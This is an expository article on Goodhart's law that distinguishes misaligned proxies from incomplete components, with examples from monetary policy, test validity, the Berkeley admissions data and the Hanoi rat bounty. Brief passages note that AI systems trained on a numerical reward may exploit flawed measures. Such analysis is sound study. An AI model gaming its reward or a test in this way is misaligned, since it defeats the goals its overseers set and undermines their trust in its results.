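# Proxies and components in target-setting: misaligned and incomplete measures

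## Goals, measures and targets

Target-setting means choosing a quantity and telling, paying or training someone or something to improve it. Governments set exam targets for schools, firms set sales quotas, and engineers train AI systems to raise a numerical score. The number almost never fully captures what the person setting the target wants. It may be only a sign of what they want, which other things can also affect, or it may measure a real part of what they want but leave out other parts.

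The goal is what the person setting the target wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. A measure is a quantity that someone observes and records. It becomes a target when an instruction, a payment or a training procedure pushes somebody to improve it. The optimiser is the person, organisation or AI system that then chooses actions to improve it. For example, a health ministry's goal might be to have emergency patients treated promptly, and one measure is the recorded number of minutes between a patient's arrival and first contact with staff. The measure becomes a target when the ministry ties a hospital's budget to it, and the hospital becomes the optimiser. The hospital can shorten the recorded wait by hiring doctors, or by posting a nurse at the door to greet each patient, which counts as first contact.

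### Goodhart's law

The best-known generalisation about targets comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation, because they thought the money supply would be easier to manage. Each country tended to pick the monetary aggregate (one of several definitions of the money supply) that had until then tracked national income, and hence inflation, most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The governor of Canada's central bank, Bouey, supposedly remarked that the targets had deserted the bank, not the other way round. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018), a reposted first-person account, that the oil shock and the other disturbances of 1973–74 could explain some of the decline. But he found it remarkable that the breakdown seemed most extreme in whichever aggregate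 a country had chosen as its target.

Goodhart made his own remark at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. He said that any statistical regularity that people have observed "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The host, the Reserve Bank of Australia (1990), lists two of his papers in the conference volumes. Goodhart meant the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line", based it on limited observation without deeper analysis, and never expected people to use it seriously.

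Most people know Goodhart's law through the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paraphrase: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was writing about the audit of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), and one of her examples was the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it distinguishes one student from another.

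Strathern's wording is catchier than Goodhart's and covers more, perhaps too much. Dan Davies objects in *goodhart as epistemologist* that replacing "statistical regularity" with "measure" lost Goodhart's point, which was about the relationship between the money supply and the state of the economy, and what happens when a policymaker changes one in the hope of changing the other. A thermostat both measures and targets the temperature of a room, and the temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat controls. The number of smallpox infections likewise remains a good measure for a campaign to eliminate smallpox. Goodhart was not against targets, either. Davies points out in *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* that Goodhart advised on the drafting of New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, the start of modern inflation targeting.

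### Principals and agents

Goodhart argues that the regularity collapses because people change their behaviour once they have an incentive to meet the target. Usually one party sets the target and another has to meet it, and economists call them the principal and the agent. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay for Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) gives as examples an employer and an employee, a client and a lawyer, and a board and its chief executive. The difficulties he names are that the two parties' preferences do not align and that the principal can measure performance only imperfectly. If the principal could verify what the agent chose to do, a fixed wage would be enough. Otherwise pay has to follow some measured outcome, and the agent may improve that outcome in ways the principal would not have wanted. An agent who shared the principal's goal would have no reason to exploit a flawed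 measure, although the measure could still mislead her.

Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, work out a simple version in algebra. A statistician fits a prediction formula to old records that nobody had any reason to manipulate, and then publishes it. The people the formula will score next, such as credit applicants, can each shift an input. If the formula gives that input the weight *b*, and shifting it by an amount *a* costs the applicant *ca*²/2, the shift adds *ba* to the score. The applicant does best by choosing *a* = *b*/*c*, which raises the score by *b*²/*c*. With a weight of 2 and a cost parameter of 4, everyone shifts the input by half a unit and gains a full point, but the outcome the score is meant to predict does not change. The old records and the relationship in them were accurate. The predictions go wrong because people now have a reason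 to change the inputs, especially those with the most weight.

### Proxies and components

In October 2025, a discussion of Goodhart's law on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, turned to whether all targets fail for this sort of reason. A commenter, godelski, had said that there are no objective metrics, only proxies. Another, AnthonyMouse, disagreed, distinguishing proxies from components.

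A proxy is a measure people use as evidence about a goal they cannot observe, but factors other than the goal can also change it. AnthonyMouse gives the example of hiring discrimination. Someone who wants to detect or reduce it may compare each race's share of an occupation with its share of the general population. A gap could come from discrimination, but also from differences in who trained for the work, who lives near it or who applied. Factors that change a proxy without a matching change in the goal are called confounders.

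A component is one of the things a goal directly requires. In the spaceship example, speed is a component rather than a proxy for some other quality, because space is so big that a slow ship is useless. Earlier in the exchange with godelski, AnthonyMouse had imagined an organisation that solicits bids for a ship to Alpha Centauri with speed as the only target. Before accepting a bid, the buyer needs to notice that the ship must also carry occupants, keep them alive and cost less than 999 trillion dollars. A builder who competes on speed alone has reason to sacrifice all of these left-out requirements, which the goal needs but the target does not mention.

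AnthonyMouse holds that Goodhart's law can apply to both proxies and components. The trouble with proxies is that "they're misaligned", so they can rise through changes that do not serve the goal. The trouble with components is that "they're incomplete", because they omit some of what the goal requires. In the same thread, ivanbelenky drew a similar distinction from reinforcement learning, the training of AI systems by reward. Sometimes the reward signal is bad. At other times the signal is fine and the optimisation legitimate, but the designer has to decide whether to restrict the permitted solutions. For example, amphetamines probably do make a sprinter run the hundred metres faster, but people may still decide to forbid them.

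A measure can be both misaligned and incomplete. If the goal is fair treatment at work, not just fair hiring, the racial make-up of an occupation is misaligned because it is affected by who applied, and incomplete because it leaves out pay and promotion. Whether a measure is a component or a proxy also depends on the goal. A ship's speed is a component if the goal is to reach Alpha Centauri, but only a proxy if the goal is to find out how good the shipyard's engineers are.

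Davies's objection suggests that Goodhart's law does not cover components, since a clock times a ship's voyage just as well after speed becomes the target as before. But there is also a regularity between a ship's speed and its overall usefulness. Among ships whose builders also cared about the passengers, the faster ones may well have been better, and a buyer could have chosen sensibly by speed. That regularity would collapse once builders started sacrificing the passengers' safety for speed. On this reading, AnthonyMouse's claim fits Goodhart's original wording rather well. Davies would probably describe the failure differently, since he thinks "teaching to the test" is a misleading name for not testing for the outcomes one wants.

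### What a reading shows

The two kinds of measure support different conclusions. If a ship would take ten thousand years to arrive, and the calculation is right, then the ship does not meet the goal, and no further inquiry into its cabins or its price will change that. A missing component settles the matter. A component that is present settles much less, because a fast ship may still kill everyone aboard. (This is cleanest where the requirement has a threshold. Where more speed is merely better, a shortfall makes the ship worse without making it useless.)

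A bad reading on a proxy is only evidence of a problem, and the strength of that evidence depends on the confounders. Suppose 20 of 100 firms discriminate in hiring, and 18 of those 20 show a large racial disparity. Of the 80 firms that do not discriminate, 24 show an equally large disparity because of who applied to them. An inspector who looks only at disparity will flag 42 firms, of which 18, or 43 per cent, discriminate. A flagged firm is therefore about twice as likely to discriminate as a firm picked at random, but most flagged firms do not discriminate. Two of the 58 unflagged firms do, so a good reading does not clear a firm either.

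These figures describe firms that nobody has yet rewarded or punished for their disparity. An employer that has to reduce its disparity can stop discriminating or lower the disparity in some other way, so the proportions that made it informative may no longer hold.

### Four mechanisms

Goodhart's remark describes a collapse but does not explain how it happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In regressional Goodhart, selecting the highest scores also selects for errors that inflate them, so the goal is met less fully than the scores suggest. In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the metric into a range where its earlier relationship to the goal no longer holds, as when the wind blows harder than an instrument can reliably record. In causal Goodhart, the party acting on the metric changes that relationship by intervening,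 as when someone relies on a model of wind speed to build so many windmills that they change the wind. In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with different goals causes the collapse, as in the possibly apocryphal story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras.

Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional form of Goodhart's law as unavoidable, because any inexact metric diverges from the goal at its highest values. They also expect the damage to grow as the metric is optimised harder, which is why they think the problem is especially serious for AI.

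The four mechanisms do not line up with proxies and components. Manheim and Garrabrant use "proxy" for any metric that stands in for a goal, and they treat both of AnthonyMouse's cases under a single heading, causes that the regulator has ignored. They do, however, write the two cases as different equations. With *M* for the metric, *G* for the goal and *X* for the ignored cause, and leaving out random error, the equations are:

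*M* = *X* + *G*

*G* = *X* + *M*

In the upper equation, the goal is one of several things that contribute to the metric, so the metric is a proxy with a confounder *X*. An agent who raises *M* by raising *X* does nothing for *G*. In the lower equation, the metric is one of several things that contribute to the goal, and *X* is a left-out requirement. Raising *M* then raises *G* by the same amount, as long as *X* doesn't change. If each unit of speed reduces safety by one unit, the buyer gains nothing, and if it reduces safety by two, the buyer loses. Addition understates the danger for the spaceship, because no amount of speed makes up for dead passengers. But it does show that the effect of improving a component depends on what happens to *X* while the agent works on *M*.

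### Three views of the distinction

AnthonyMouse argues that proxies and components fail for different reasons, and that this matters in practice because a principal using components can at least try to list the important ones that are missing. godelski replied that every measurement is a proxy, even a tape measure's reading of a metre, and that misaligned and incomplete measures are less different than they look. A third view, from the economics of incentive pay, is that these labels matter little. On this view, a measure is a good target if each action open to the agent changes it in the same way as it changes the goal, whether the measure is a proxy or a component.

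Some of this disagreement is about words, but some is about questions that evidence could help answer. When a target omits a requirement, does the agent neglect it, leave it alone or improve it along the way? Can a principal find out whether a proxy is sound before attaching rewards to it, given that the rewards may make it unsound? Do AI systems trained on a proxy go wrong in the same way as those trained on a component? How long does a list of requirements have to be before an agent whose interests differ from the principal's can no longer find a gap in it?

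## The view that proxies and components fail differently

AnthonyMouse distinguished misaligned from incomplete measures in a forum comment, but psychologists who design tests had made a similar distinction decades earlier, for practical reasons. The designer has to remove something from a test if its scores depend on something irrelevant, and add something if it omits part of the subject. The best argument for treating these as two separate faults is that neither repair fixes the other fault.

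### Two threats to a test

Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) names two major threats to measuring a construct, the quality a tester wants to measure. In construct underrepresentation, the test is too narrow and misses important aspects of the construct. In construct-irrelevant variance, people's scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct, though Messick accepts that what counts as irrelevant depends on how the tester defines the construct. He is mostly concerned with reliable differences, which come out the same way each time, so a school could not remove them by averaging scores from two sittings.

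Irrelevant influences can lower or raise a score. A chemistry test written in difficult prose gives weak readers, and people with limited English, lower scores than their knowledge of chemistry warrants. Messick calls this irrelevant difficulty. Irrelevant easiness arises when the format of a question gives away the answer, when some pupils already know the passage in a reading test, or when a musician has often practised the piece in a sight-reading exercise. Once the score becomes a target, people may be tempted to cheat by exploiting irrelevant easiness. A music teacher whose pay depends on sight-reading results can find out which pieces the examiners like and drill the pupils in them. Irrelevant difficulty can do harm even when nobody cheats, because a chemistry teacher whose pupils are still learning English will look worse than she is.

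These influences are confounders. The other fault is underrepresentation, in which a measure leaves out a requirement. Fitzpatrick's *The Meaning of Content Validity* gives the example of an algebra test that covers linear algebra and logarithms well but contains no trigonometry. Its scores may be perfectly accurate for what it covers, but they are a weaker basis for conclusions about a pupil's overall skill in elementary algebra.

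Testers also look for the two faults in different ways. To find missing content, they ask experts to compare the questions with a definition of the subject, which they can do before anyone takes the test. Experts may not spot an irrelevant influence by reading the questions, so some of the specialists Fitzpatrick reviews also recommend studying the scores, for example to see whether reading ability affects mathematics results.

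Messick thinks that both threats are present in every assessment. If the algebra test also has badly written word problems, adding trigonometry will not help the poor readers, and the school will still learn nothing about trigonometry if it only rewrites the word problems. So the view is easier to defend as a claim that measures can have two different faults than as a claim that every measure is one of two kinds.

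### Samples and signs

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, credit Goodenough with distinguishing tests that serve as "signs" from tests that serve as "samples". A block test is a sign if its score predicts something an employer cares about, even though he does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks. A work sample, such as a typing test for a typist, tests the behaviour that the employer wants.

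Signs and samples need different justifications. On Cronbach and Meehl's account, the employer would defend a sign by showing that scores correlate with job performance. He would defend a sample by defining the whole range of behaviour that interests him and drawing the test systematically from it. A sign fails when the correlation fails, and a sample fails when it leaves out something important.

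The difference grows when candidates start preparing for the tests. Practising for the typing test makes them better typists at work, but practising for the block test makes them better at arranging blocks. The employer may have found his correlation among people who had not practised, so it may not hold for those who have. The typing test still covers only part of the job. A secretary also has to keep confidences and get messages right, and the test gives candidates no reason to learn either.

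### Attributes and utility functions

Decision analysis, which helps people choose between options when they have several objectives, has its own version of this distinction. An attribute is the scale an analyst uses to record how far an option achieves an objective. Keeney and Gregory (2005), in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, distinguish natural, constructed and proxy attributes. In a road-safety programme, the number of deaths would be a natural attribute. If the analyst also cares about how unpleasant the roads are for pedestrians, and no ready-made scale exists, she can create a constructed attribute by writing her own scale from 0 to 10. The number of speeding fines would be a proxy, since it also depends on how many police officers are on duty.

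Keeney and Gregory want an attribute to be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. Only a proxy attribute is indirect by design; natural and constructed attributes describe the objective itself. Analysts can deal with missing requirements earlier, when they list the objectives. The number of deaths may be a flawless attribute for safety, but the programme can still go badly because nobody listed journey times as an objective.

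In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth separates three kinds of proxy. The paper discusses a model in which a true utility function depends on every feature of the world that matters, and someone maximises a simpler function instead. A subset proxy depends on only some of those features, as when a person who cares about health counts steps. A correlated proxy depends on different features altogether, which the person uses because she believes they go together with what she values. The third kind depends on all the right features but has too simple a formula, usually because nobody knows how much weight each feature deserves.

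Neth's subset proxy is one or more components, and his correlated proxy is a proxy in AnthonyMouse's sense. His proxy with a simplified formula is neither. Suppose the true value is 3*x* + *y*, the target is *x* + *y*, and each of ten units of money buys either one unit of *x* or two of *y*. An optimiser will spend everything on *y*, which scores 20 on the target and has a true value of 20. Spending everything on *x* would score only 10 but have a true value of 30. The principal loses a third of the achievable value because the target's weights are wrong, even though the target omits nothing and no outside cause affects it. The view therefore needs to allow for a third fault.

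The two versions from psychology are not independent, because Messick builds on Cronbach and Meehl. But decision analysts and Neth started from other problems, which makes it likely that the distinction is real and useful. This agreement does not make it likely that the two faults always do different damage, and Neth's main theorem, about what happens to features that a target leaves out, extends to correlated proxies too.

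### Berkeley, 1973

Graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, provide a well-documented example of a confounder. Officials noticed that the university had admitted a smaller share of women than of men for autumn 1973, and the associate dean feared a lawsuit. *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (The Refsmmat Report, 2016) found that nobody sued, although many textbooks report a lawsuit.

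In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975), Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell wanted to know whether an applicant's sex had influenced admissions decisions when it was irrelevant to the qualifications for entry. They could observe only who had applied and who had got in, not what had influenced the people who read the applications.

Berkeley admitted 3,738 of 8,442 men, or 44 per cent, and 1,494 of 4,321 women, or 35 per cent. At equal rates it would have admitted about 1,771 women, 277 more than it did, a shortfall far too large to be due to chance. Since each department mostly made its own decisions, Bickel and colleagues reasoned that if the campus was short of 277 women, "we ought to find somebody" who had turned them away, and they looked for the departments responsible. Of the 85 departments where they could make the comparison, four had admitted significantly fewer women than expected,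 a total deficit of 26 women, and six had admitted significantly fewer men, a total deficit of 64.

The explanation lay in where people had applied. Women made up almost two thirds of the applicants to English and 2 per cent of those to mechanical engineering, and they tended to apply to departments that were harder to get into. The six largest departments show the pattern:

| Department | Applicants | Women among applicants | Men admitted | Women admitted |
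|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 933 | 12% | 62% | 82% |
| B | 585 | 4% | 63% | 68% |
| C | 918 | 65% | 37% | 34% |
| D | 792 | 47% | 33% | 35% |
| E | 584 | 67% | 28% | 24% |
| F | 714 | 48% | 6% | 7% |

Together, these departments admitted 44.5 per cent of the men and 30.4 per cent of the women, according to R Documentation's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley*. But just over half of the men and only 7 per cent of the women had applied to A or B, which admitted nearly two thirds of their applicants. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

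*Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) removes the effect of department choice by weighting each department's admission rates for men and women by its total number of applicants. The weighted average admission rate was 39 per cent for men and 43 per cent for women. Bickel and colleagues made a similar correction for the whole campus. They multiplied the number of women applying to each department by that department's overall admission rate, and the results summed to an expected 1,433 women. Berkeley had admitted 1,493, so the shortfall of 277 became a surplus of 60.

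Nobody at Berkeley was trying to improve the gap, but an invented example from Bickel and colleagues can be extended to show what would happen if they did. The department of machismatics admits half of its applicants, 200 of 400 men and 100 of 200 women. The department of social warfare admits a third, 50 of 150 men and 150 of 450 women. Both departments are fair, but the university as a whole admits 45 per cent of the men and 38 per cent of the women. If a regulator ordered the university to close the gap, it could expand social warfare until that department also admitted half of its applicants. The university would then admit 275 of 550 men and 325 of 650 women, half of each, which would close the gap without making the committees any fairer.

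Bickel and colleagues saw the danger of attaching penalties to such a number. They wrote that federal agencies would have felt justified in withholding research funds from the university based on the uncorrected figures. Those funds supported graduate students, so withholding them would have hurt women as well as men.

The corrected figure is better evidence, but it is still a proxy. It can hide discrimination in opposite directions. If machismatics admitted 250 men and 50 women, and social warfare admitted 200 women and no men, the shortfall of 50 women in the first department would cancel the surplus of 50 in the second, and the corrected figure would be zero.

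It also rests on an assumption that men and women applying to the same department are equally well qualified. In *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) recall William Kruskal's objection that comparing applicants within departments misleads if some hidden cause affects both where people apply and whether they get in. Suppose only very well-prepared women dare to apply to an engineering department, while only half of its 100 male applicants are well prepared. The committee admits 40 of the 50 well-prepared men, 10 of the other 50, and 50 of 100 women. Men and women are admitted at the same rate, but a well-prepared man has an 80 per cent chance of admission and an equally well-prepared woman only 50 per cent.

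*Evidence for Police Discrimination* takes this line of thought furthest, using Simpson's paradox to argue that comparisons of rates are no evidence for or against discrimination without assumptions about the situation that produced them. At Berkeley, the quality of the correction depended on the assumptions about why people had applied where they did.

### A fast ship with no food

A target can fail even when there is no confounder. Suppose a buyer wants to travel to Alpha Centauri, a little over four light years away, within fifty years. She works out that the ship must average at least a tenth of the speed of light, and makes that the only target. Food and air are heavy, so the winning builder packs only enough for ten years. The ship averages a tenth of the speed of light and arrives after about 44 years, but everyone on board has died.

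The speed reading is accurate, and the buyer needed that speed. If the builder doubled it, the trip would take about 22 years, and the passengers would still starve on the way. Neither better instruments nor an adjustment like the one Bickel and colleagues made would help, because the reading is already correct and nothing irrelevant affects it. The buyer also needs a target for supplies.

At Berkeley, a second target would not have helped to interpret the first. If the regulator had also required equal dropout rates for men and women, the admissions gap would still have depended just as much on which departments they applied to.

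### Symptoms, means and parts

Proxies and components fail differently because they relate to the goal in different ways. A measure can be a symptom of the goal, a means to it or a part of it. For a patient with an infection who wants to be well again, her temperature is a symptom, taking antibiotics is a means, and freedom from pain is a part of being well.

One way to tell a proxy from a component is to imagine changing the measure by the most direct route available. A cold bath will lower the patient's temperature but leave the infection unchanged. Taking more of the antibiotic may cure her, but only through further events that won't happen if the bacteria are resistant. Relieving her pain, by contrast, is itself one of the improvements she wanted. But a doctor whose only target is pain relief could give her morphine and ignore the infection. This would repeat the fault in the spaceship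 example, because the relief is real but is only part of what she wanted.

Measurement theory has a similar contrast between latent constructs, which researchers measure through their effects, and formative constructs, which they build from parts. *Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates* compares the usual treatment of latent constructs, such as depression severity, to the way physicists measured temperature using volume, and proposes that formative constructs are aggregates.

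The difference between hiring discrimination and a racial disparity fits this scheme well, because the disparity is at best a symptom of discrimination. Speed, AnthonyMouse's leading example of a component, fits less well. Someone buying a spaceship to reach Alpha Centauri would happily take a slow ship if there were a short cut. Speed is therefore a means to arriving rather than part of the goal, so calling it a component looks like a mistake.

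The objection is right about speed, but it barely weakens the view. Suppose the buyer drops speed and sets a target of arriving within fifty years, which is part of what she wants. The builder with ten years' food meets that target too, and the passengers still die. Besides, average speed determines journey time on a fixed route, so no confounder can raise the speed without shortening the journey.

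Other means can be achieved without advancing the goal. If the buyer had asked for a high top speed, the builder could have supplied a ship that reaches it for an hour and then travels slowly for centuries. A school can add hours of teaching without its pupils learning anything. A means behaves like a proxy when its measure can rise without progress toward the goal, but it behaves like a part, and can safely be called a component, when the goal requires it and any gain in it advances the goal. AnthonyMouse's phrase "the direct requirement" covers both parts and means of this second kind.

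This makes the distinction harder to apply, because a principal cannot tell from the measure alone whether it is a proxy or a component. She has to know how it is connected to what she wants, and people disagree about the effects of many means, such as the effect of homework on learning.

### Two kinds of repair

A principal can correct or replace a target that is a misaligned proxy. In the Berkeley admissions case, the proxy can be corrected by finding the confounder, comparing like with like and recalculating. To replace a proxy, the principal looks for a measure closer to the goal. Bhadane and colleagues quote an example from Judea Pearl, a hypothetical experiment in which all the women keep their choice of department and change only the sex on the application form. A regulator who suspects an employer of racial discrimination can similarly send it pairs of applications that differ only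 in the applicant's apparent race. A difference in the replies is much stronger evidence than the make-up of the workforce, because the regulator has kept everything else about the applications the same.

Correcting a proxy once may not be enough. Neth considers a principal who lets someone optimise the best available proxy, stops them when things get worse, and then constructs a better one. This assumes that she can tell when things are getting worse without measuring the goal, which seems reasonable for some public policies. She can also require good results on several proxies at once. This should help where the proxies have different confounders, since an action that inflates one may not inflate the others. But Neth points out that even a set of proxies can miss important things that nobody can measure.

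If a target is an incomplete component, the principal should usually keep it and add what is missing. The buyer was right to ask for speed, and she should now also ask for fifty years of food and air. The hard part is noticing what is missing before the ship leaves. *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) reports experiments in which people listed more objectives when researchers gave them category names to think about or challenged them directly with a warning. The extra objectives were no worse in quality, and other kinds of help worked less well.

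A requirement the principal adds may itself need a proxy. The buyer can weigh the food, but she cannot observe before launch whether the air system will run for fifty years. She will probably rely on an inspector's certificate, which a builder can get by making a safe ship or by finding a lenient inspector. The list of targets is then more complete, but one of them is misaligned. She needs a better inspector, or a test of the air system that the builder cannot rig, because adding more targets will not make the certificate trustworthy.

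## The view that every measure is a proxy

The spaceship buyer tried to complete her list of components and ended up relying on an inspector's certificate, which is a proxy. On godelski's view, she was bound to rely on a proxy. She was already relying on one when she asked for speed, because people can measure speed or length only through an instrument that other things can also affect.

### Rulers and lasers

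godelski's main example is the metre. A tape measure is an object that someone has calibrated to estimate length. A laser rangefinder sends a pulse of light at a wall, times its return and converts the time into a distance. If the pulse comes back after 20 nanoseconds, it has travelled about 6 metres, so the wall is about 3 metres away. One extra nanosecond of delay in the electronics adds 15 centimetres to the reading without moving the wall. The delay is a confounder, as department choice was at Berkeley.

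This is nitpicking for everyday purposes, godelski concedes, since a tape measure follows length very closely. Measures of more abstract goals, such as hiring statistics, are much less precise, but they differ from tape measures only in degree. The practical worry is that people who think they have an objective metric will stop interpreting it, as godelski believes bureaucrats do when they try to run things from a spreadsheet.

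A stronger claim is that misaligned and incomplete measures are less different than they look. godelski compares a more careful definition of what one wants to measure to replacing a tape measure with a laser. On this view, a buyer who adds food and air to her list is refining a rough estimate of what makes a good ship.

Algebra supports this claim better than godelski's own comparison does. With *M* for the metric, *G* for the goal and *X* for whatever the principal has overlooked, a proxy with a confounder has the form *M* = *X* + *G*, and a component with a left-out requirement has the form *G* = *X* + *M*. Subtracting *X* from both sides of the second equation gives:

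*M* = *G* − *X*

On this view, a requirement left out of the metric looks like a confounder with a minus sign. Whether the metric includes a confounder or omits a requirement, it differs from the goal by an amount that the principal has ignored.

The two cases differ once an agent acts. Raising a confounder by one unit raises *M* by one unit without changing *G*. Lowering a left-out requirement by one unit lowers *G* by one unit without changing *M*. Both actions widen the gap between metric and goal equally, but only raising the confounder benefits the agent. An agent has no reason to lower the requirement unless doing so frees something that can raise *M*, as leaving out heavy food did for the spaceship builder.

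As AnthonyMouse replied, greater precision would not make up for an omission either. When godelski wrote that no goal can be measured directly, another commenter, esafak, answered that revenue can be. Suppose a firm pays its sales manager based on revenue. She sells 100 lamps at $10 each, and each costs the firm $8, so revenue is $1,000 and profit is $200. If she cuts the price to $7 and sells 200, revenue rises to $1,400 but the firm loses $200. The firm knows its revenue to the cent, but the target omits costs. Incompleteness is therefore different from imprecision, and AnthonyMouse has the better argument on this point.

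### One mechanism for every case

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), whose fields include neuroscience, economics, ecology and the study of science, develop the unifying view further in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. They argue that Goodhart's law and its many relatives are all instances of "proxy failure". In their account, a regulator has a goal and rewards or selects agents according to a proxy for it. They use "regulator" to mean a principal, but extend the term to markets, brain circuits and peahens, and their agents need not be conscious or even active.

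Their opening example is Hanoi in 1902, where French officials, afraid of plague, paid for every dead rat. The corpses piled up, so the officials began to pay for tails instead, at one cent each. Rats without tails soon appeared, and some residents started breeding rats. When the scheme ended, the breeders released their now worthless rats, and the rat population surged.

John and colleagues think three limits apply to almost any regulator, so on their view the officials could hardly have avoided using a proxy. A regulator can reward only what it can observe, and nobody could run a continuous census of rats. It cannot foresee everything agents might do. And it has to choose between options, which it can do consistently only if it can rank them on a single scale.

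This last limit is a problem for anyone who hopes to avoid proxies by listing components. A buyer comparing bids on speed, food and price must still decide which bid is better. If her choices are consistent, they amount to a formula that gives each bid a single score, and that score is a proxy for the ship's overall value. Some commentators on the article recommended using several proxies that may conflict. John and colleagues reply that this can reduce the risk or slow the failure, but that combining many measures into one score does not remove the risk.

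On their account, pressure towards proxy failure arises when agents face consequences that depend on the proxy and the system is complex enough for the proxy and the goal to have partly separate causes. Some actions then advance only the goal, some advance both, and some raise only the proxy. In Hanoi, sealing food stores would have reduced the number of rats without producing any tails. Killing rats did both, and cutting off a rat's tail and releasing the rat produced only a tail. The officials wanted people to kill rats, but by paying for tails they encouraged whatever produced tails most easily.

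AnthonyMouse's distinction still applies within this mechanism. An action that raises only the proxy exploits a confounder, while one that advances only the goal serves a requirement the proxy leaves out. John and colleagues draw the two as separate arrows in their causal diagram. In all their cases, agents face the same pressure whether the target is misaligned or incomplete, but to repair the target, a principal still has to know which arrow is causing the problem.

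The account does strongly support another of godelski's points, that people acting in good faith can exploit a metric without knowing it. John and colleagues argue that proxy failure requires no intention. For example, addictive drugs directly raise the dopamine signals that the brain uses as a proxy for an action's value. The brain then strengthens the patterns that lead to drug-taking, without any intention to cheat. AnthonyMouse, who blames the principal-agent problem, accepts that people can sacrifice things they care about to meet a target they set themselves, but expects them to notice sooner.

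John and colleagues do not claim that every proxy fails. Some biological signals have such a direct causal link to the quality they advertise that an animal cannot fake them. Other proxies inflate, as school grades do, but some of these stay informative because everyone's score rises together. The view that every measure is a proxy therefore does not imply that every measure will fail.

### Failures without feedback

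The journal printed 20 commentaries with the article. In their response, *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity*, Braganza, John and colleagues (2024) say the commentaries confirmed that the various cases reflect one core phenomenon, though the details of the exchange are less clear-cut.

Kapeller and colleagues object that a proxy can fail before anyone optimises it, because it usually overlaps only partly with the goal. They cite scientific publishers, which have profit margins of 20 to 40 per cent but benefit from indirect public subsidies and from articles and reviews that researchers supply without pay. Profit would therefore be a misleading measure of what publishers contribute even if no publisher had ever changed its behaviour to increase profit.

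John and colleagues responded by distinguishing open proxy failure, where the proxy is poor for reasons unrelated to optimisation, from closed proxy failure, where optimisation makes the proxy worse. They consider the distinction essential because the two can require opposite responses: relying more on the proxy may help in an open failure but tends to add to the damage in a closed one.

One of John and colleagues' examples is quotas for women and minorities. A commentator, Szocik, had argued that quotas do not eliminate racism or sexism. John and colleagues reply that this objection is mostly about how little quotas cover, which could be a reason to use them more widely, and they call representation "one important component of a solution". That is close to AnthonyMouse's idea of a component, something worth having that is not enough by itself.

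However, the distinction between open and closed failure does not match the one between components and proxies. The racial make-up of a workforce is a misaligned measure of discrimination even if no employer is trying to change it, so its failure is open. A ship's speed is a component, but it becomes less closely linked to the ship's overall value when builders throw out food, which is a closed failure. The exchange shows that "proxy failure" covers cases that need different treatment, and that asking whether a measure is misaligned or incomplete is not enough to classify them all.

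Another commentary, by Higgins and colleagues, offers better evidence for the unifying view because it describes how an omission can produce misalignment. They argue that psychologists tend to keep a test's simple scores and drop evidence about the test that is hard to communicate, especially evidence from theory. They call this "proxy pruning". For example, researchers use the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test to compare social ability across countries and clinical groups, usually by adding up scores on its 36 items. A meta-analysis of its internal consistency (how well the items agree with one another) found that half of the estimates fell below the conventional standard. Researchers who leave out such checks may be comparing groups on a score that partly reflects something other than social ability.

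### One skill in two tests

John and colleagues also reject the idea that a system has a single correct goal. Addiction, for example, is a failure for the person and, as one commentator put it, a success for the dopamine system. What counts as either of the two faults in a test also depends on the goal. Messick, who thinks both faults are present in every assessment, gives the example of skill in communicating mathematical ideas. This skill may well be an irrelevant influence in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of what the examiner wants to measure in a test of "mathematical power", a broader ability that American mathematics teachers adopted as a standard.

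Suppose Anna scores 9 for knowledge and 4 for communication, and Ben scores 7 and 8. On a multiple-choice test that measures only knowledge, Anna leads 9 to 7. On a test that also asks for written explanations and counts both skills equally, Ben leads 15 to 13. Adding the explanations misaligns the test if the school wants to know who has more mathematical knowledge, but completes it if the school wants to know who has more mathematical power and values both skills equally.

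This is probably the best example for the view that the two faults are closely related, since a single change to the paper causes one or fixes the other. But the school can't say which has happened until it decides what it wants to know. After that, the two faults require opposite changes. Messick's remark that irrelevance is a "tricky and contentious" matter applies to the school's decision.

### Effects of a whole and parts of a whole

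Statisticians have two models for the relation between a construct and its indicators, the individual items that researchers record. In a reflective model, the construct causes the indicators. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* gives the example of latent maths skill, which causes a person's answer to whether two plus two equals four. *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* writes the model as:

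*yᵢ* = *λᵢη* + *εᵢ*

Here *η* is the construct, *yᵢ* is one of its indicators, *λᵢ* is how strongly the construct affects that indicator, and *εᵢ* is error. Whispering the answer to a pupil changes *yᵢ* but not her skill, *η*.

In a formative model, the indicators make up the construct. *Depicting patient-reported outcome measures within directed acyclic graphs* describes such a construct as existing because of the combination of its indicators. In the simplest version, the analyst multiplies each indicator *xᵢ* by a weight *wᵢ* and adds up the results:

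*η* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

Raising an indicator with a positive weight now raises the construct by definition. Reflective indicators behave like proxies, and formative indicators like components.

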